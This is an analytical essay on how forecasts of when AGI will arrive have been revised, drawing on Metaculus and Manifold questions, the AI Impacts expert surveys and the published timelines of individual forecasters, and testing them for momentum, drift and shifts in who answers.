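The dates of the three late-2024 readings are estimates. The two copies of the weak question show 1,516 and 1,523 forecasters, compared with 1,554 on 21 December 2024. About 16 people a month joined over the following months, and at that rate both copies come from around October. The date in the last row is also uncertain, because the page is undated and 26 October is only when someone saved the copy.

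### Later in 2021, then much earlier

The weak date was 2033 at some point in 2020 and then moved into the 2040s, according to a Scott Alexander post that New Savanna quotes. It therefore moved at least seven years later in about two years. No-news drift can't explain a change that large, since even the Pareto case allows only two years of drift per year.

The pseudonymous writer gwern, commenting on Chris_Leong's post, noticed the same rise on the harder question and couldn't explain it. He remembered 2021 as a year of strong evidence that larger models keep getting better. If there was no bad news, the date probably rose because the mix of forecasters changed or because the crowd misread the evidence. Anyone who extended the trend at the start of 2022 would have expected still later dates, but the date then had its biggest fall on record.

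In April 2022 the weak date moved from the 2040s to 2033, mostly within about a week. Alexander suggested three causes: the image generator DALL-E 2, the language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, a result on how best to divide computing power between a model's size and its training data. But Yudkowsky had also just announced that he expected AI to kill everyone fairly soon, and Alexander worried about an information cascade, in which people in a small community copy one another's alarm. He said he didn't know whether such cascades move forecasts.

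A few dozen alarmed people could have produced a fall this large, so its size doesn't show that the crowd had reached a considered judgement. The question had only about 300 forecasters then, and in one week that month fewer than 20 new predictions moved the median from 2043 to 2039. On the afternoon of 19 April, the median moved five months in under three hours.

### Gato

DeepMind announced Gato the following month. The weak date fell from January 2032 on 21 April to January 2029 on 19 June, so the crowd probably moved it about three years earlier in response to Gato, much less than the fall in April.

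The Metaculus crowd's AGI date had already fallen by about ten years in April 2022, the month before Gato was released. Kokotajlo's criticism that the crowd should have moved before Gato has some merit, but it fits the crowd of 2021 better, when dates were moving later. He considered his own AGI forecasts better than the typical Metaculus forecast, though he thought it reasonable for outsiders to trust Metaculus over him.

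Gato removed David Johnston's doubt that anyone would bother to build one system for both language and games, but that may not explain all of his move from 2034 to 2026. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, he adds that the crowd was at 2042 when he was at 2034, and that he tends to defer to the crowd somewhat. The 2042 figure must come from before the April fall. If he weighted the crowd's date and his own equally, his own date would have been 2026 all along, and the April fall would have moved his published forecast to 2029 before Gato appeared. The weight he used is unknown, but a forecaster who defers to the crowd in this way can change their published date by years without changing their private view.

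Johnston's original doubt has held up well. In May 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four criteria because it was the only one with an opponent. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted that test as passed and only the Atari game as unmet. But he credited the other three criteria to three different models, and the question requires one system to meet all four. The question was still open that October. Few companies have much reason to train a flagship model on a 1984 video game, so the crowd's date depends partly on whether anyone chooses to do it.

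A commenter on Chris_Leong's post defended people who had updated late. The commenter argued that most of them couldn't try the new systems until the public release, and that to outsiders the claims about GPT-4 sounded much like earlier claims about IBM's Watson, which had disappointed. If that is right, they updated late only because they lacked information that insiders had.

### Two lines that failed

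In March 2023 a commenter called Gabe M fitted a straight line to the whole history of forecasts on the harder question. The forecast date for AGI had been moving earlier by 5.5 years per calendar year. If that trend continued, the forecast date would equal the current date on 9 October 2025, and AGI would arrive then. Using only the data from 2022 onwards, the rate was 16 years per year and the arrival date was 31 October 2023.

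This was as much a joke as a forecast, but it is a useful test of momentum because he fixed the lines before the later data existed.

| Date | Line through all the data | Line from 2022 onwards | Crowd's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2023 | late 2039 | mid-2033 | about 2033 |
| 22 February 2025 | early 2029 | already past | April 2030 |
| 30 October 2025 | already past | already past | June 2033 |

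In February 2025 the full-history trend line was within about a year of the crowd's date, but only because it had started nearly seven years later than the crowd's date. Over the 23 months to February 2025, the line fell by more than ten years, while the crowd's date fell by about three. By October 2025 the crowd's date was back at 2033, roughly where it had been 31 months earlier. The trend implied a fall of 14 years over that period.

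Another commenter, dsj, objected at the time that the choice of curve can decide the answer in advance. He saw one steep update in early 2022 and little clear movement after that. The next two and a half years fit his description much better than they fit either line.

The weak question gives the same result. The readings used here start on 19 June 2022, the first after Yudkowsky's complaint, and leave out any taken less than a month after the previous one. They give ten revisions, five to earlier dates and five to later ones. Only three of the nine pairs of neighbouring revisions went in the same direction. With nine pairs, a researcher would usually miss a correlation of 0.4, so some momentum may remain, but a pattern that anyone could have used to predict each next revision should have been easier to see.

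There can be good news without a trend. Over those 52 months the weak date moved 16 months earlier, though without news it should have drifted later. If that drift was half a year per year, the news made the date about three and a half years earlier than it would otherwise have been.

### Recent moves and no-news drift

From 31 August 2025 to 26 July 2026, the weak date moved from April 2027 to August 2028, or about 1.5 years per calendar year. A constant hazard would move it only one year per year, so the crowd also seems to have been reacting to bad news.

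In August 2025, the Metaculus crowd put the middle half of its probability between 9 January 2026 and 5 June 2030. Roughly 36% to 40% of the total lay before 26 July 2026. A forecaster who learned only that the system hadn't appeared by that date would remove this probability, moving the median to about mid-2029. The actual median was August 2028, nearly a year earlier. Either the news on balance pointed to earlier dates, or many forecasters hadn't yet removed the dates that had passed.

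The date for the harder question moved quite differently. It went from April 2030 in February 2025 to June 2033 in October 2025, a shift of more than three years in eight months. By the same calculation, the passage of time explains at most a little over half of that shift. The date then moved eight months earlier between October 2025 and July 2026, although the passage of time could have moved it up to about a year later. Comparing only the readings from about October 2024 and July 2026 would hide nearly all of this movement, because the date was July 2032 in the first and October 2032 in the second. 80,000 Hours reports that the date moved two years later between February 2025 and February 2026.

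Both dates then moved earlier between July and October 2026, the weak one by a year and the harder one by nearly two. Todd describes AI news from the same months, including an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September, which mathematicians had not yet verified, and hundreds of solutions to other open problems by October. He had forecast that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it had reached 94% by September 2026.

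Neither question has research mathematics among its criteria. A proof may show that AI companies are making faster progress in general, but it is little evidence of whether one of them will enter a system for Montezuma's Revenge. The one-year move on the weak question suggests that many forecasters treat it as a question about AGI in general, so the published date is not quite a forecast of the event in the question.

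### Probabilities for fixed years

Medians are a poor basis for testing, but the saved copies of the harder question also include the dates by which the crowd gave AGI a 25% and a 75% chance of arriving. Drawing straight lines between those points gives the approximate probability of AGI by a fixed year.

| Reading | 25% date | 75% date | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
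| Late 2024 | June 2027 | April 2042 | 45% | 60% |
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2038 | 52% | 68% |
| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2045 | 37% | 55% |
| October 2026 | March 2028 | October 2036 | 51% | 72% |

The probability for 2030 rose by about 7 points, fell by 15 and then rose by 14. The average revision is about +2 points, with a t-statistic of 0.2, so there is no sign of drift in one direction, but three revisions would be unlikely to reveal drift even if it existed. The squared revisions add up to about 0.05. A forecaster who starts at 45% should expect them to total about 0.25 by the time the question closes, or 0.08 over two of the roughly six years if news arrives evenly, so the swings are not excessive. However, four snapshots miss any movement between them, and the movement test has almost no power when forecasts are this close to 50%.

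The weak question allows a sharper check. On 18 July 2025 the crowd gave a 25% chance of a weakly general system by 28 December. If the hazard was constant over that period, six weeks without such a system should have lowered the chance to about 19%. On 31 August the crowd's 25% date was 9 January 2026, so it still gave about 23% or 24% to the December deadline. The forecast had barely fallen, although more than a quarter of the time had passed. The question was still open after the deadline.

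The October 2026 reading suggests that forecasters had neglected to update their forecasts, although good news in those weeks could have made up the difference. Its 25% date is 23 September 2026, about a month before the copy was saved. Unless that copy is older than it seems, the crowd still put at least a quarter of its probability on dates that had already passed. If forecasters removed that quarter, the median would move from September 2027 to about autumn 2028.

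Some forecasters may think that a system has already met the criteria and that Metaculus will recognise it later. In that case the past dates belong in the forecast. But if the past dates come from people who haven't updated their forecasts, the weak date should drift predictably later as they return to the question. That is the opposite direction from the drift Yudkowsky complained about.

### Who is forecasting, and why they would bother

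The weak question had about 300 forecasters in April 2022 and about 1,800 in October 2026. More than four in five of the 2026 forecasters had therefore not yet made a forecast when the big fall began, so we can learn little about how individuals changed their minds by comparing the community forecasts from those two months.

Newcomers could also have caused the 2025 reversal without anyone changing their mind. The harder question had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025 and at least 1,750 by the end of October, so at least 250 people joined while the predicted date slipped by three years. Under Metaculus's weighting, the newest 60 or so forecasts on a question of that size hold about half the total weight. But the newcomers may have agreed with everyone else.

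Forecasters have little reason to keep their predictions on these questions up to date. The weak question is due to close on 1 January 2200 unless it resolves sooner, and the other a week earlier. A forecaster who spots a mistake in the crowd's date can add another prediction but can't profit by trading on the mistake, as a Betfair trader could. Anthony's question page also lets users vote for the factors that matter most to the forecast. In October 2025, an AI becoming a student at an art school in Vienna had 22 votes, and reliable AI agents had one.

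### Dates that don't seem to fit together

Metaculus also asks how many months will separate the weakly general system from the first superintelligence. In March 2023 the median was 42.6 months, or about three and a half years. A commenter, Christopher King, pointed out that the crowd also expected about eight years between the weakly general system and the general one. Since a superintelligence should be able to do whatever the general system can, the crowd seemed to expect the harder achievement first. Another commenter replied that the questions use different criteria. King answered that even under those criteria, superintelligence can't arrive before the general system.

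The gap had narrowed to ten months by October 2026, when the weak date plus the median wait of 28.1 months came to January 2030, compared with November 2030 for general AI. These forecasts are compatible, because adding two medians doesn't generally give the median of the total. The middle half of the forecast for the wait runs from 8 months to almost ten years, and the weak date has a long tail too. If the two are independent, combining the full distributions puts the median date for superintelligence at around the end of 2031, a year after general AI. The 2023 gap was much bigger and may have been a real inconsistency, or the same effect with wider distributions. Only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question by 2026, so the forecasts come mostly from different people.

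### What Manifold adds

Manifold has a copy of the harder question with the same criteria, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Its expected date was 2036.04 in both April and December 2025, and 2036.38 in April 2026. Over roughly the same period, the Metaculus median moved by about three years. Manifold's figure is a mean, which may partly explain why it is later and ought to make it more useful for testing. But only 23 people had traded, and the identical April and December figures probably mean that nobody was trading between those months.

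Another Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, had 268 traders. When it opened, the Metaculus median for the weak question was 18 October 2025, which implies a slightly better than 50% chance by the end of that year. By March 2025 the traders gave it 29%, close to the 31% or so implied by the Metaculus distribution from the previous December. One trader who bet against it cited Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a single system, which had also worried Johnston before Gato.

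Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* stood at 5% in April 2025. It used a broader definition of AGI, requiring a system that could perform any intellectual task a human can. Most of the gap between that 5% and the 29% from a month earlier comes from the difference in definitions.

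## What repeated surveys of experts can show

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, but AI Impacts invites people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. It has asked nearly the same questions four times since 2016, but it draws a fresh sample for each round, so its results don't show how any one researcher's forecast changed.

### The four rounds

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gives early results from the second, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the third. AI Impacts ran the fourth in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 with a short notice headed *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The figures below for the fourth round come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), published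 by the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

| Round | People invited | Response rate | Answers analysed | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | 21% | 352 | 2061 | late 2130s |
| Summer 2022 | Authors at the same two | 17% | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | Authors at six venues | 15% | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
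| December 2024 | Authors at six venues | 10% | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The last two columns give the year by which the group's combined forecast reaches a 50% probability. HLMI stands for high-level machine intelligence and FAOL for full automation of labour. Later publications imply 2060 for HLMI in the 2022 round, which is why people describe the change in the next round as 13 years.

Grace described the 2022 HLMI forecast as about eight years shorter than the 2016 one. She was comparing waiting times, which fell from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved only two years earlier. Over the same period, the FAOL date moved in the opposite direction, by more than 20 years.

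### One survey, several dates

The survey defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It defines full automation of labor (FAOL) as the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

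An occupation is a collection of tasks, or one complicated task, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but researchers surveyed in 2023 put it 69 years later, and those surveyed in 2024 put it 56 years later.

Sarma and colleagues say FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain some of the gap. But the question includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points to smaller differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the FAOL question comes after several questions about particular occupations. Respondents who have just thought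 about surgeons and truck drivers may find it harder to imagine machines replacing everyone. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

The form of the question also affects the answers. AI Impacts asks half the respondents for the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and the other half for the chance that it arrives within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, the first group's median date for a 50% chance was 2043. The second group's median answers were 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40, which puts the 50% date at 2063. That 20-year difference is larger than the change in the HLMI date across all four rounds.

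Even good forecasters' answers seem to depend on how AGI is defined. The XPT's superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for an AI system that met four criteria, including passing a two-hour Turing test and playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In a follow-up survey a few months later, Hadshar reports, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, would arrive by 2070. The groups differed, with about 33 people answering the first question and 78 the second, but the change in definition probably explains most of the difference.

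None of this by itself undermines the trend in the AI Impacts dates. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) confirms that the questions have barely changed, so a bias that stays the same size cancels out when one compares rounds. But the bias could change size. After ChatGPT, the phrase "every task" may have made more people think of writing and programming, and fewer of plumbing. That would move the HLMI date earlier even if nobody had changed their mind about robots.

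### From three answers to one year

To get a single date, AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers, averages the probabilities for each year, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. Averaging the years themselves would be misleading because a few people give enormous numbers. In 2023, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years.

The fitted curve is a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters and so usually can't match a respondent's three answers exactly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data he examined. But when he used curves that passed through all three answers, the group's forecast hardly changed, apparently because most of the original fits were acceptable.

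How one combines the answers matters much more. In the 2023 round, the HLMI question gave 2047 and the FAOL question gave 2116. Adamczewski treats them as two versions of the same question and pools the answers, which gives 2073. A writer who wants an early or late date can quote just one of the two questions. Of seven academic works Adamczewski found that cited either date, six gave only the earlier HLMI date and one gave both.

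He also takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean, though he has very little confidence that this is better. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, many respondents give probabilities close to 0% and many others close to 100%. If a few people switch between these groups, the median can jump from one extreme to the other, while the mean moves only slightly. A series that changed methods between rounds could therefore show a large revision even if nobody had changed their forecast.

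The shape of the group's probability curve also affects how large a change looks in years. In 2023 the group gave HLMI a 20% chance by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. A straight line between the last two points gives 56% by 2060, but such curves usually flatten as they rise, so the group's probability for 2060 was probably nearer 60%. The 2022 group had given 50% by about 2060. The 13-year move in the 50% date therefore reflects a rise of perhaps ten percentage points in the probability of HLMI by 2060.

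The same calculation puts the 2023 group's probability of HLMI by 2042 at about 41%. The 2024 group gave 50%, so the five-year move in 2024 was a rise of about nine percentage points. The two moves are about equal in probability, although one is more than twice as large as the other in years.

### When the average moves and nobody does

A change in who answers a survey can move the median forecast further than the mean. If half of one sample says 2040 and half says 2080, and in the next sample 75% say 2040 and the rest say 2080, the mean moves from 2060 to 2050. The median moves to 2040 as soon as more than half of respondents say 2040.

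To separate revision from composition, one needs to know who answered both times. Let S₁ and S₂ be the average forecasts of those people in the first and second rounds. Let L₁ be the average of the people who then left, who made up a share l of the first sample, and J₂ the average of the people who joined, who make up a share j of the second. Then

change in the average = (S₂ − S₁) + j(J₂ − S₂) − l(L₁ − S₁).

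Only the first term is revision. In another example, the people who stayed and the people who left both averaged 2060 in the first survey. In the second, those who stayed averaged 2056, and joiners, who made up 60% of the sample, averaged 2046. The overall average would again move from 2060 to 2050, with four of the ten years due to revision and six to composition. The formula is exact for mean dates and for average probabilities by a fixed year, but not for medians or for AI Impacts' combined date.

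The mix of respondents to the AI Impacts surveys could have changed between rounds in at least three ways. The 2023 round invited authors from six venues, up from two in 2022. People also enter and leave AI research each year, and those who think AGI is close have an extra reason to enter. The kinds of people who chose to answer may also have differed between rounds.

Critics usually raise that last point about the level of the forecasts. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that a 15% response rate leaves room for serious bias, because researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates in 2023, which is somewhat reassuring, but groups defined by traits such as region or seniority may not capture how people feel about AI.

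A constant bias has little effect on measured revisions, but a change in who answers can look like a revision, and the response rate fell from 15% to 10% between 2023 and 2024. Suppose that half of all researchers expect a median wait of 15 years for HLMI and half expect 60, each with a constant hazard. If both groups respond at 15%, averaging their probabilities gives a median wait of 27.9 years. If the response rate then falls to 12% in the 15-year group and 8% in the 60-year group, the 15-year group makes up 60% of the sample and the median wait drops to 24.1 years. This modest divergence in response rates shortens the wait by nearly four years though nobody has revised a forecast, while the actual HLMI date moved by five years. Nobody has shown that response rates diverged in this way.

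A change in who answers the survey can also hide a revision. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to at the venues from which AI Impacts recruits. If those researchers expect HLMI sooner than their academic colleagues do, having too few of them makes the group's forecast later. The true revision among AI experts would then be larger than the published one.

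### Tests that work with fresh samples

If AI Impacts keeps sampling the same population in the same way, the average forecast can still be tested for drift, because an average of rational forecasts has an expected change of zero, given what all the forecasters already knew. Sampling error isn't much of an obstacle. If individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between the averages of two samples of 700 has a standard error of only 1.6 points, so a ten-point change is far too large to attribute to sampling error.

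These surveys are a weak test of predictable drift because the respondents all react to the same news. Four rounds give three changes in the HLMI date, all towards earlier years. If earlier and later moves were equally likely, three changes would all go the same way a quarter of the time. Inviting another 10,000 researchers to each round would make each date more precise, but there would still be only three changes.

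A researcher can adjust for known changes in the mix of respondents by sorting answers into groups, such as regions, and giving each group the same share of the total in every round. Region could matter a lot, because in the 2016 survey researchers from Asia expected HLMI in about 30 years and those from North America in about 74. If these figures behaved like averages, a shift of ten percentage points from North American to Asian respondents would move the overall date 4.4 years earlier, and a 13-year move would require a shift of about 30 points. Reweighting by region would remove that effect. The same method works for seniority and field, but not for traits that nobody recorded, such as how much time someone spends reading about AGI.

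The economist Angus Deaton proposed a way to follow groups through surveys that never ask the same person twice. Analysts group respondents by a trait that doesn't change, such as the decade in which they finished their doctorates, and compare each cohort's average from round to round. The resulting pseudo-panel keeps an influx of new doctoral students from looking like a change of mind among everyone else. Changes in who is sampled can still affect the cohort averages in AI Impacts' surveys, because a researcher stays in the population only while she keeps publishing.

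Pseudo-panels also make momentum harder to detect. If a cohort's average is too high by chance in one round, it will seem to rise and then fall back, which creates a false negative correlation between revisions. Suppose a cohort has 100 respondents whose probabilities have a standard deviation of 30 points. The sampling error in its average is then three points. If the cohort's true revisions have a standard deviation of five points and a correlation of 0.2, the correlation between its measured revisions will be

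(0.2 × 5² − 3²) / (5² + 2 × 3²) = −0.09.

Momentum of the size that Dovern and colleagues found in individual growth forecasts would therefore look like slight overreaction. Deaton's method estimates the sampling error and subtracts its effect. But no correction can make up for having only four rounds, which provide just two pairs of successive revisions per cohort. The first revision in each cohort also covers six years, while the others cover about 14 months.

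Only 738 people answered in 2022, so at least 2,040 of the 2,778 who answered in 2023, or 73%, were new. Even if nobody revised their forecast, these newcomers could in principle have moved the average probability by as much as 73 points. The actual change was about ten points, so this limit can't rule out turnover as the explanation for all of it.

Suppose that half of the 2023 respondents had published only at the four added venues, and that authors at the original two still gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. For the overall average to reach 60%, authors at the added venues would have had to average 70%. A 20-point gap between people who publish at neighbouring conferences is possible but hard to believe, so the extra venues probably don't explain the whole move. A better check, if the data include each respondent's venue, is to recalculate the 2023 date using only NeurIPS and ICML authors.

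### What needs the same people

Fresh samples can't show whether a researcher who revised one way last time will probably revise the same way again. Suppose that two halves of a population give these probabilities of AGI by 2045 in three rounds:

| | Half of the researchers | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady revisions | A | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| | B | 40% | 50% | 60% |
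| Reversals | A | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| | B | 40% | 30% | 60% |

In the first case, everyone's answer rises by ten points twice. In the second, each person's answer rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Yet the two cases produce the same set of answers in each round. In the second round, for example, half the population says 30% and half says 50% in both cases. Even a survey of every researcher would give identical results for the two cases unless it recorded who gave each answer.

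A panel survey can show whether the same people change their forecasts over time. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered the 2016 survey and also questioned researchers who hadn't. Among those resurveyed, the combined date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The newly contacted researchers, however, had much the same expectations as the 2016 respondents had held, and Hadshar lists the study's overall date for human-level AI as 2060.

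The group was small and the 14-year change wasn't statistically significant. The result is still the most direct published evidence on how AI researchers revised their forecasts before 2020, and it doesn't support the idea that their AGI dates were already moving earlier. Fresh samples alone would have shown no change. But a two-wave panel records only one revision per person, so it can't test for momentum either, which takes at least three waves.

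The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which has been running since 2025, can provide repeated forecasts from experts. In 2026, its median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Although 2050 is later than AI Impacts' 2042, this doesn't show that experts became more cautious, because the two surveys differ in their respondents, definitions and conditions. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100 also makes the median earlier. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a conditional median of 2050, gives it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

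Researchers should be able to use the panel to test individual momentum even though its members all see the same news. They would subtract the average revision in each wave, which removes the effect of news that moves everyone equally, and check whether people who revised their forecasts upward more than average in one wave do so again in the next. This would identify slow updaters within the panel, but it couldn't show whether the whole panel is slow, because subtracting the average also removes any drift that the members share.

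Panels have their own weaknesses. People drop out, and those who stay may be the most interested in AI. Taking part may also change them, since someone who has to give an AGI date every year will probably think about it more. Careless answers cause false reversals, as sampling error does in a pseudo-panel. These problems are less serious than not knowing whether anyone revised their forecast, which is the problem with surveying different people each time.

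### The flat years and the jump

The HLMI date was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in Zhang's overall 2019 result and 2059 in 2022. It moved only two years earlier over a period when large language models went from research projects to commercial products. It then moved about 13 years earlier in 14 months.

The simplest model of underreaction doesn't produce this pattern. A group that closes 30% of the gap each year would close 88% of it in six years, so by 2022 the date should already have reflected most of the progress made soon after 2016. Delayed reaction fits better if most researchers weren't thinking about AGI until something forced them to. They would then have answered the 2022 survey with much the same assumptions as in 2016 and reconsidered only after ChatGPT came out that November.

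The timing of the 2022 survey gives this some support. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* was open from 12 June to 3 August. That spring, the Metaculus crowd had already brought its weak AGI date forward by more than a decade. The researchers had access to the same papers, and many were better placed to understand them, but their date was almost the same as six years before. Either the crowd overreacted or the researchers hadn't yet taken in the news. The researchers later moved towards the crowd, which makes the second explanation more plausible, but it could also mean that hype spread and both groups got carried away.

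There was also plenty of real news between the two rounds, including the release of GPT-4 as well as ChatGPT. AI Impacts, in its summary of the 2023 results, called the period "an eventful fourteen months". Metaculus forecasters, who had already reacted once, moved their date for the harder AGI question again, from 2040 at the end of October 2022, as Hadshar records, to about 2033 the following March. If even people who were following AI closely moved seven years in five months, much of the researchers' 13-year shift could be a fair response to news that nobody had in the summer of 2022.

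The change in the sample looks like a partial explanation at best. If it were the main cause, the date should have jumped when AI Impacts added four venues and then stayed roughly where it was. But the 2024 round used six venues again, and the date moved another five years earlier, while the FAOL date moved 18 years earlier. The extra venues can't account for these shifts, though the fall in the response rate could account for some of them.

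The 2024 move is also what we would expect if experts react late, since people who have started to reconsider may take more than one round to finish revising their forecasts. But OpenAI released its first reasoning model between the two rounds, so the move could equally be a response to new information.

Forecasters read each other's work, so some of the agreement between different methods comes from one forecast influencing another. Counting how many kinds of forecast moved the same way therefore doesn't settle the matter. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift is more convincing because it appears in independent methods, including surveys and prediction markets. But one XPT team justified earlier dates by citing the moves on Metaculus, a revision by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, and the AI Impacts survey, including Grace's remark about eight years.

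Another round with the same six venues would be a better test, particularly if it covered a period of disappointing AI news. The Metaculus date for general AI slipped by more than three years between February and October 2025. If researchers were still catching up with developments from the early 2020s, their date should have kept moving earlier through those months. If they were responding to news as it came, their date should have stalled or moved later too. AI Impacts could make the comparison easier by also asking every respondent for the probability of HLMI by the same calendar year in each round, such as 2045. The survey currently asks about 10, 20 and 40 years from the date of each round, so comparing the answers requires fitting a curve first.

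## The revision histories of individual forecasters

A few forecasters have each published several AGI dates over time, often with reasons. Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, these series record individual revisions, but they are short, and most of the forecasters changed what they were forecasting from one date to another.

### Ajeya Cotra

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Her median date for its arrival was about 2050. By August 2022 her median was 2040, as Stein-Perlman reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (2022). Over the same two years, her probability that it would arrive by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. A calibrated forecaster who starts at 15% has up to a 43% chance of reaching 35% at some point,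 so a rise of this size isn't suspicious in itself.

Her reasons are more informative than the size of the change. She listed seven, roughly in order of importance, and surprisingly fast progress on benchmarks came sixth. The first was that she had lowered the capability threshold she was forecasting. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote scientist does. By 2022 she thought that automating most machine-learning research would be enough, because it would speed up everything else. That conclusion did not depend on any AI release, so she could in principle have reached it in 2020.

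The seventh reason was a mistake. She had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Her forecast assumed that this amount would double every 2.5 years, so the error equaled about eight years of falling hardware prices. Correcting it moved her date by less than eight years, because hardware prices were only one input. An outsider who had checked the figure in 2020 could have predicted the direction of this part of her revision.

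Cotra also said she had a reason to update slowly, because a big change would make people think worse of her earlier judgement. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early. She didn't know what to do about either bias.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of her report's premises held up well, but that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Her more recent forecasts are for other milestones. In early 2026, her median for "AI research parity", the point at which an AI company would do better to fire all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020, was early 2030. Comparing that date with her 2040 date for transformative AI would exaggerate how far her forecast had moved.

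### Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland

Lifland reconstructed both men's histories in January 2026. The April entries below come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier. "TED-AI" is the project's term for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Kokotajlo's forecast | Median | Milestone | Reason on record |
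|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | Human-machine intelligence parity | None |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | High-level machine intelligence | None |
| November 2020 | 2030 | A "point of no return" | None |
| August 2021 | 2029 | AGI | None |
| December 2022 | 2027 | AGI | None |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic; a slowdown in pretraining, the first stage of training |
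| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | TED-AI | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | TED-AI | Faster progress in coding |

The table's weakest entries are those that show Kokotajlo's date moving 40 years earlier between 2018 and November 2020. The first two medians are guesses based on the probabilities he gave for 2040, which were 30% and then 40%, so a rise of ten percentage points accounts for 20 of the 40 years. The other 20 come from comparing a date for human-level AI with a date for a point of no return, which could arrive earlier.

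Since then his median has stayed between 2027 and 2030, so he is a poor example of someone whose date keeps moving earlier. His moves towards later dates in 2025 didn't require much evidence of slower progress. With a constant hazard, three years without AGI would alone have moved a median from mid-2027 to mid-2030. It is more surprising that he still gave 2027 in January 2025, two years after he first gave it. Evidence of faster progress, such as GPT-4, may have cancelled the effect of time passing. But if he just hadn't adjusted for the time that had passed, his later moves that year were predictable.

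| Lifland's forecast | Median | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Agreement with a forecast by Holden Karnofsky; a suspicion that AI people lean towards early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Forgotten; probably GPT-4 and Cotra's revision |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Forgotten; partly time spent with people who had earlier dates |
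| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from a forecasting model; high scores on RE-Bench |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Two versions of that model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | The new model, adjusted by judgement |
| April 2026 | about mid-2033 | A faster METR trend and new AI systems |

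Lifland's date moved 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025, and he can't say for certain what caused 15 of those years. From December 2024 on he gives reasons, but they often concern his own forecasting models. In July 2025 he revised his date both in response to evidence about AI and to correct a mistake, and the record doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Ryan Greenblatt's fixed deadline

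Greenblatt, the Redwood forecaster whose reaction to GPT-5 came up earlier, has the easiest series to test because he gave probabilities for the same deadline three times. In early 2025, he put the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 at 25%. He lowered it to 15% that August and raised it to about 26% the following spring in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026).

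The headline figure in that post is just under 30%, almost double the previous one. But Greenblatt had switched to forecasting AI research parity, which is slightly easier to reach than full automation, and a footnote gives 26% for the old milestone. About four points of the apparent 15-point rise therefore came from the new definition.

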